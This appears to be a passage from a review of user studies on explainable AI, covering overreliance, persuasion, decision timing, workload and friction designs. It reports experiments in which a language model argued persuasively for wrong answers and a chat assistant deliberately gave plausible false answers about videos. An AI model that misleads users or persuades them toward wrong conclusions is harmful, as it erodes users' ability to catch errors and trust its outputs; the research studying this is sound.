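In the exam experiment, people accepted the AI's answer 87% of the time when they said that a reasoning trace had helped them understand how the AI reached it, and 36% of the time when they said it had not. But their judgements were correct less often when they found the trace helpful (56%) than when they did not (67%). A muddled trace may have been a useful warning that the answer was wrong. However, people rated the traces after judging the answers, so some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already rejected its conclusion. People rated one-sided explanations most favourably,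 calling them helpful in 83% of responses, even though they were worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones with these explanations than with traces or two-sided arguments.

What people say about an AI can also differ from how far it persuades them in conversation. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked psychology students 30 questions about physics, probability and similar subjects, each with two possible answers. The students then discussed five of the questions with a language model that argued for an answer the researchers had chosen. Over the first four conversations, the model was always right, right half the time or always wrong. In the fifth, it argued against the student's own answer, and was right for about half of the students. Students learned the correct answer after each conversation in the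 first experiment, but not in the second.

| Model's record in the first four conversations | Persuaded in the fifth, with feedback | Rated frequency of errors (1 to 7) | Persuaded in the fifth, without feedback | Rated frequency of errors (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 3.0 | 90% | 3.0 |
| Right half the time | 80% | 4.6 | 88% | 4.0 |
| Always wrong | 61% | 5.6 | 89% | 4.0 |

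Without feedback, students said that the model that was always wrong made more errors than the one that was always right, but they followed both equally often. They seem to have had some suspicion of the bad model but didn't act on it, so a questionnaire alone would have made them seem more careful than they were.

The persuasion rates are high partly because students had been unsure about the fifth question. The researchers estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance. A third experiment used the question each student had answered most confidently and correctly, so the model always had to argue for a wrong answer. Without feedback, it still persuaded 48% of students after it had always been wrong and 38% after it had always been right, a difference that was not statistically significant.

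When whole groups were compared, ratings of persuasiveness often matched how often people were actually persuaded. Students rated the model as more persuasive than a bare hint such as "The correct answer is A", and 42% switched answers after a conversation, compared with 17% after a hint. In a fourth experiment, people rated language models as more persuasive than human advisers, and followed the models' advice 83% of the time, compared with 65% for humans. Ratings may therefore be good enough to show that one way of giving advice is much more persuasive than another, but they are much less useful for showing whether people will resist bad advice.

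Jones and colleagues also provide some evidence that argument can inform people. They looked at the first four conversations in the third experiment, for students who received no feedback and disagreed with the model. The model persuaded 81% of them when it argued for the right answer and 48% when it argued for the wrong one, a difference of 33 points. With bare hints, students followed 25% of right hints and 32% of wrong ones. The arguments therefore often helped students tell good advice from bad, which they could not do from hints alone. The students had been confident in their answers to these questions, so they probably knew enough to notice a weak argument. Across all four experiments, the estimated advantage of arguing for the truth was about 17 points when people had been 90% confident in their own answer, and about 1 point when they had been 50% confident.

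### Persuasion in a good cause

Many people would be better off if they followed good advice more often. If an explanation raises the acceptance rates for right and wrong outputs by the same number of points, x, the share of correct yes-or-no decisions changes by (2p − 1) × x, where p is the proportion of outputs that are right. This is a gain whenever the AI is right more than half the time. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, such an explanation does harm on balance only if accepting a wrong output is more than nine times as bad as rejecting a right one. On this view, it would be perverse to withhold a convincing explanation of good advice just because it would also have been convincing if the advice had been bad.

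This argument is most plausible for health behaviour. Advice to walk more or eat more vegetables is right for nearly everybody, and the usual problem is that people ignore it. Marusich and colleagues cite an experiment by Altay and colleagues in which information from a chatbot improved people's attitudes to COVID-19 vaccines and their intentions to get vaccinated. Calling that overreliance would be odd, because the advice was sound and the people who took it were better protected.

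An explanation interface usually has to present whatever the AI produces, including its mistakes. The same language model that writes a convincing case for a vaccine will at other times write one for a wrong diagnosis. People may get little warning that the AI is wrong, as the students who talked to a model that was always wrong show. An AI that is right 90% of the time on average can still be right much less often for some groups of users. For example, advice to exercise more is generally sound but may be dangerous for someone with an undiagnosed heart condition, who will find the explanation as convincing as everyone else does.

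The expected gain from persuading a person to accept the AI's decision is also smaller than it seems if someone else could simply carry out that decision. Bansal and colleagues point out about the early experiments that if the AI is so accurate that people should nearly always accept its output, the best results come from leaving people out. The usual reason for keeping a person in the decision is that she may catch the AI's errors, and an explanation that makes her more likely to accept every output makes her worse at catching them.

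This objection has less force for health behaviour, because people have to change their behaviour themselves. Persuasion is easier to defend when a person has to act on advice that others have already checked than when she has to check it herself. The user with the heart warning has to do both. She has to make the appointment, and she is also the only one who might remember that the pain began when she was moving a sofa, which bears on whether the warning is right.

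## Timing studies of whether explanations speed people up

An explanation could help people check an AI's output faster by showing them where to look, but reading it also takes time. Which effect is larger in a study depends partly on when the researcher starts timing.

### Where the clock starts

Time on task is the most common objective measure of efficiency in the studies that *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) surveyed, but researchers time different parts of the task.

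| What researchers time | Start | End | What the time leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Explanation appears | User moves on | Thinking that comes later |
| First decision | Case appears | User commits to an answer before seeing the AI's | Any effect of the AI |
| Revised decision | AI's answer appears | User gives a final answer | Time already spent on the case |
| Whole task | User begins | User finishes | Which step took the time |

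Suppose a user studies a case for 20 seconds, then accepts or rejects the AI's answer in 4 seconds if it comes alone and 12 if it comes with an explanation. With the explanation, she takes three times as long if timing starts when the AI's answer appears, but only a third longer (32 seconds against 24) if it starts when she first sees the case. Now suppose the explanation is on the screen from the start, and she studies the case for only 8 seconds because of it. She then finishes in 20 seconds, 4 seconds faster than without the explanation.

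To show that explanations save time, a study also needs a group that sees no explanation. People rated films much faster with tag clouds than with a keyword table, but without such a group, the comparison couldn't show whether explaining had saved time. Starting the timer late can also hide part of the delay, as in the experiment with propaganda-style explanations.

In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, the whole session lasted about five and a half hours per person, including breaks and technical delays. Participants took longer at first when the AI's help came with explanations, partly because the instructions required them to engage with the explanations. Some eventually took about the same time with or without them. One participant saved time by checking only the events the AI had flagged, which meant that any events the AI missed would not be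 caught.

### What makes an explanation slow to use

Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, recruited 600 people online to check recommendations for aliens. Participants saw facts about an alien, a recommended meal or medicine, and a list of if-then rules that supposedly explained the choice. They had to say whether the recommendation followed from the rules. Because the recommendations were for aliens, participants could not rely on what they knew about food or medicine.

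Response times ran from when the question appeared to when the person pressed "submit", and the analysis of times included only correct answers. Each extra line of rules added 3.8 seconds for meals and 3.3 for medicines, and lowered people's rating of the explanation by 0.17 and 0.19 points, respectively, on a 10-point scale. Going from two lines to ten therefore added about half a minute and lowered the rating by roughly one and a half points. Surprisingly, people were 12 to 15 seconds faster when a new concept was spelled out inside a long rule than when it had its own name and definition.

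Narayanan and colleagues conclude that these variations had little effect on accuracy, but their figures suggest that longer explanations lowered it. They describe the analysis as a logistic regression, but the size and precision of the coefficients fit a linear one. If it was linear, each additional line lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points, or 9 to 14 points between two lines and ten. The review *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* also summarises the result as lower accuracy with longer explanations.

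In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, the same group (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) ran a larger version with 900 people and added two tasks: predicting what the AI would recommend, and working out whether a changed fact would change the answer. An extra line added only about one second this time, while an extra concept added about six. In the experiment on length, the questions about changed facts took 14 to 21 seconds longer than the prediction questions, as much time as a dozen or more extra lines would add. Designers who want fast explanations should therefore consider what people have to do with them before shortening them.

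Lage and colleagues also had participants rate their "subjective satisfaction" on a scale from very easy to very hard to use. These ratings largely followed the measured times, which is some evidence that people notice when an explanation slows them down. But the participants were online workers, who earn more per hour when they finish sooner, and Lage and colleagues point out that this alone could make quick questions more pleasant. Ease of use also differs somewhat from perceived efficiency, which researchers seldom compare with measured speed.

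Only 367 of the 900 people passed the practice questions and stayed in the analysis. The average times therefore describe people who could already follow such rules, on questions they got right. A confusing explanation can look fast if slow readers give up and answer wrongly, because their times are then left out of the average.

### Long tails, logarithms and ratios

Decision times can't fall below zero, but an interruption, such as answering the door, can make them very long. Most times are therefore short, and a few are much longer. If five people take 4, 5, 6, 7 and 120 seconds, the mean is 28.4 seconds, which isn't close to any of their times, and the median is 6.

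Researchers who remove extreme times have to choose a limit. Lage and colleagues excluded six people who took more than five minutes on a question. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), in which people guessed what a game-playing AI was trying to achieve, counted at most 60 seconds per question when it related time to accuracy.

The alternative is to analyse the logarithms of the times, which reduces the influence of very long times without excluding any participants. Averaging the logarithms of the five times above and converting back gives about 10 seconds. A difference between two averages of logarithms converts back into a ratio, so such studies report that one explanation took "twice as long" as another rather than "five seconds longer".

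Ratios have a drawback too, because they don't show how much time an explanation adds. An explanation that makes people take four times as long adds 12 seconds to a 4-second decision and 15 minutes to a 5-minute one. An employer who pays for every minute needs the arithmetic mean of the decision times, including the unusually slow decisions.

### A few seconds for each explanation

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked 283 people to predict whether Portuguese university students would graduate or drop out. For each of 15 students, participants studied a table of grades, family background and debts, then made a first prediction. They then saw the AI's suggestion, which was right for 11 of the 15, and made a final prediction. One group got no explanation. The others saw how much each entry in the table had counted towards the suggestion,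 through coloured highlighting in the table, a bar chart or a text.

Final choices took 13.2 seconds on average, but the median was only 5.9, so Spillner and colleagues analysed logarithms.

| Explanation | Time for the final choice, compared with no explanation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighting | 1.9 times as long | 1.4 to 2.6 |
| Bar chart | 3.2 times as long | 2.1 to 4.9 |
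| Text | 4.0 times as long | 2.7 to 5.9 |

Every kind of explanation slowed people down, at least by this measure. Highlighting added the least time, probably because it appeared in a table that people had already studied, whereas text takes time to read. The intervals for bar charts and text overlap so much that either could be the slower format.

When the AI's suggestion matched their first choice, people took about half as long (54%) as when it didn't. They abandoned an answer the AI had confirmed in only 0.68% of cases, so the explanation had very little chance of exposing a mistake that the person and the AI had both made.

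Participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's advice in 44.8% of cases, so many can't have read much of it. In the groups with bar charts and texts, the researchers hid an instruction to pick the wrong answer in one explanation, and 87% of people missed it. That figure somewhat overstates how often people ignored the explanations, because the instruction came with the easiest case, where everyone had already chosen the answer the AI suggested. Efficiency had the lowest weight of the five criteria in the heart study, but people paid to work through 15 cases evidently tried to save time on reading.

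Deciding quickly did not visibly harm accuracy. Final choices made in under two seconds were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% of those that took more than 20 seconds. People decide easy cases faster, so this doesn't mean that hurrying helps. Overall, people were right 65.5% of the time on their own and 72.3% with the AI, which is about how accurate they would have been if they had always followed it.

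The longer formats were also more persuasive. People switched to the AI's answer 42.9% of the time when it disagreed with them. Spillner and colleagues write that people were 6.5 times as likely to switch with a text as with no explanation, but that figure is an odds ratio. It corresponds to a rise from about 36% to 79% for the baseline case in their model, which makes switching roughly twice as likely.

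Whether people switched for good reasons depended on the format and on their experience with AI. In the table, people who switched to a wrong suggestion gave up a correct answer.

| Participants and explanation | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI experience, all formats | 51.0% | 40.2% | 10.8 points |
| AI experience, all formats | 47.1% | 32.3% | 14.8 points |
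| No AI experience, text | 76.7% | 73.3% | 3.4 points |
| AI experience, text | 51.1% | 36.9% | 14.2 points |
| AI experience, bar chart | 53.0% | 59.0% | −6.0 points |

People without AI experience followed the text explanations almost as readily when the texts supported a wrong suggestion as when they supported a right one. They evidently did not use the extra time they spent on the texts to find the flaws. AI experience did not always protect people either, since experienced people shown bar charts switched to wrong suggestions more often than to right ones.

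These subgroup figures are descriptive, and some must rest on few decisions. The formats are also hard to compare because the groups with bar charts and texts took part in a second round, for which the researchers had replaced the simulated AI with a trained model. If the new model made its mistakes on different students, some of the contrast with the highlighting and no-explanation groups could come from the cases rather than the format.

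Other studies also give little support to the idea that slow users are careful users. In the study of the game-playing AI, the correlation between people's total time and their accuracy was 0.325, so differences in time accounted for about a tenth of the differences in accuracy. In *Explaining Classifications to Non Experts* (2022), people judged an AI's readings of handwritten digits, some familiar and some in Kannada, an Indian script they did not know. For familiar digits, they took 15.4 seconds when the AI had misread the digit and 11.5 when it had read it correctly. For Kannada, they took 15.4 and 13.3 seconds, but they still struggled to recognise the errors. They may have sensed that something was odd without knowing enough to identify it.

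### Combining speed with accuracy

Anyone can decide faster by accepting more mistakes. To correct for this, the psychologists Townsend and Ashby proposed the inverse efficiency score, which *On the Utility of Integrated Speed-Accuracy Measures when Speed-Accuracy Trade-off is Present* defines as

inverse efficiency score = average time for correct answers / proportion of correct answers

Lower scores are better. If people take 12 seconds with one explanation and are right 80% of the time, the score is 12 / 0.8 = 15. If they take 9 seconds with another and are right 60% of the time, the score is 9 / 0.6, which is also 15.

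The two explanations tie even though people made twice as many mistakes with the second. That might be acceptable in exchange for speed when choosing a film, but not when deciding whether chest pain needs a doctor. Guessing can even produce a better score than using either explanation. Someone who answers yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, at two seconds a toss, scores 4, which is better than either group's score.

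The score equals the seconds spent per correct answer only if the average time includes wrong answers. For example, a hundred decisions averaging 12 seconds each take 1,200 seconds, and if 80 are correct, that is one correct answer every 15 seconds. Most studies leave out the time spent on wrong answers, although the original proposal was to consider it, according to *Comparing Self-Report vs. Performance Measures of Attentional Control and Efficiency*. If people spend longer on the questions they get wrong, leaving out that time makes an explanation look more efficient than it is.

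*Further Tests of the Utility of Integrated Speed-Accuracy Measures in Task Switching* calls the score arbitrary because no one can know whether speed and accuracy affect it equally. A newer alternative, the balanced integration score, gives them equal weight. As *Examining the effects of passive and active strategies on behavior* describes it, researchers express accuracy and time as standard deviations from the average, then subtract time from accuracy. A group that is one standard deviation more accurate and one standard deviation slower than average scores 0.

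Giving time and accuracy equal weight is still a choice, and how many seconds a correct diagnosis is worth can't be calculated. It is better to publish both measures side by side so readers can weigh them themselves.

### Fast help that was wrong

In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026) had 917 people answer questions about news videos in three rounds. Some had only the videos, while others could also ask a chat assistant that had processed them. For one group, the assistant was reliable for two rounds and then gave plausible but false answers in the third. The assistant answered questions rather than explaining its own outputs, so the study is evidence about AI help in general.

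| Time in the third round, compared with videos only | Videos under 1 minute | Videos of 1 to 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful assistant | 15.1% less | 37.1% less |
| Deceptive assistant | 1.5% more | 24.1% less |

Deceptive help saved less time, and none for short videos. Møller and colleagues suggest that some people became suspicious and checked the video. Consistent with this, the share of questions for which people asked the assistant and then watched the relevant part of the video rose from 7.9% to 15.7% for short videos, and from 9.9% to 13.8% for long ones. But most people did not check, and their average confidence stayed around 4.5 out of 5.

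For long videos, measuring only completion time would have made the deceptive assistant look successful. People who used it finished 24% sooner than people who had only the videos, but the published figures imply that they got roughly 43% of the answers right, compared with 70–80% for the video-only group. Their time per correct answer was roughly 25–40% higher.

The time saved also depends on when timing starts. The assistant processed the videos during a three-minute preparation stage, so it could reply instantly once the round began. Someone who gives an assistant a new video at home may have to wait for it to be processed, and if the clip is less than a minute long, even a short wait could cancel out the time saved.

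### Mental workload

Two explanations can take the same amount of time while one is far more tiring, so researchers usually supplement timing data with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that Hart and Staveland published in 1988. People rate a task on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration, and how well they think they performed. In the full version, they also compare the scales in 15 pairs and pick the more important one in each. A scale's weight is the number of times they picked it. Many researchers skip the pairs and average the six ratings.

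The simple average of the six scales can hide a large change in one of them. If a dense explanation raises mental demand from 40 to 70 out of 100 and changes nothing else, the average rises by only 5 points. The time-pressure scale doesn't measure perceived efficiency, because a person can feel unhurried and still think the task took too long.

Low workload, like a short decision time, can mean either that the explanation spared the user the hard part of the task or that the user skipped it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) measured mental demand with a single statement, "I found this task difficult". People who found the task harder did worse when the AI was right, but better at one part of the task when the AI was wrong.

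### Slowing people down or making checks cheaper

Buçinca and colleagues tested whether designers should slow people down on purpose. Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and chose a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. A simulated AI was right 75% of the time. In the ordinary designs, its suggestion and explanation appeared immediately. One of these designs also showed a confidence level when the AI was unsure. Three other designs slowed people down by making them click to see the suggestion, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds.

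| | No AI | Shown at once | With friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI to a wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Followed the AI's whole wrong suggestion | – | 30% | 26% |

Friction cut overreliance on the AI's choice of ingredient by 16 points, but the drop for the whole suggestion, including the replacement, was not significant. Even with friction, people answered correctly far less often on the questions the AI got wrong than people who worked without the AI.

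Accuracy across all meals didn't improve either, so friction must have lowered accuracy when the AI was right. Judging from the averages, people picked the right ingredient in those cases about 67% of the time with friction and 72% without it, a loss of about 5 points, compared with a gain of 19 points when the AI was wrong. If those differences stayed the same, friction would raise overall accuracy only with an AI that was right less than about 80% of the time. With a more accurate AI, friction would be worthwhile only where accepting a wrong output did more harm than rejecting a right one.

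Participants found the designs with friction more complex, but on average they did not like or trust them significantly less. Dislike was concentrated among people who enjoy demanding thought, who also benefited most. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using friction only in the few cases where it is likely to improve decisions, which would at least limit the irritation.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking against the risk of being wrong, and that many explanations fail because checking them is as much work as doing the task. They propose explanations that make checking easy.

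They tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path, which ran through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong. The path did not clearly reduce overreliance in small and medium mazes, but it did in large ones, with an estimated effect of 1.74. The estimates appear to be in log odds, which would make this a large effect, equivalent to a fall in overreliance from 50% to 15%. An exploratory analysis also found that people were more accurate in the large mazes when they saw the path.

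The same path written out in words ("left, up, right") was no better than no explanation, presumably because it took so much effort to follow. When the highlighting changed colour after crossing a wall, overreliance fell to zero, but only 15 people saw that version and each faced about three wrong suggestions, so the true rate could be several per cent. People also overrelied less when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent.

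These results support the claim that people overrely on AI less when its answers are easy to check, but the theory explains other findings less convincingly. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that friction may have worked in the meal experiment by making the task harder, yet in their own mazes people overrelied more when the task was harder. Their other suggestion, that following the AI takes more effort when there is friction, fits better. But a theory that allows both explanations is difficult to refute.

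Neither Buçinca and colleagues nor Vasconcelos and colleagues timed their participants' decisions, so Buçinca and colleagues can't say how many seconds people spent for each mistake they avoided. Vasconcelos and colleagues infer the effort of checking from the size of the maze and the form of the explanation. They did put a price on that effort in their last experiment, where people gave up about 19 more credits out of 100 for highlighted paths than for written ones. This shows a preference, but 19 credits were worth less than two cents.

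Where a quick check exists, it seems the better option because it can improve decisions without making people wait. But a maze is an unusually favourable case. A path that reaches the exit without crossing a wall proves that the answer is right, whereas a list of influential readings doesn't prove that someone has heart disease. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians had no time for explanations of individual predictions and asked instead for evidence that the tool had been clinically validated. They could read that evidence once, before relying on the tool, so it would not slow down each decision.
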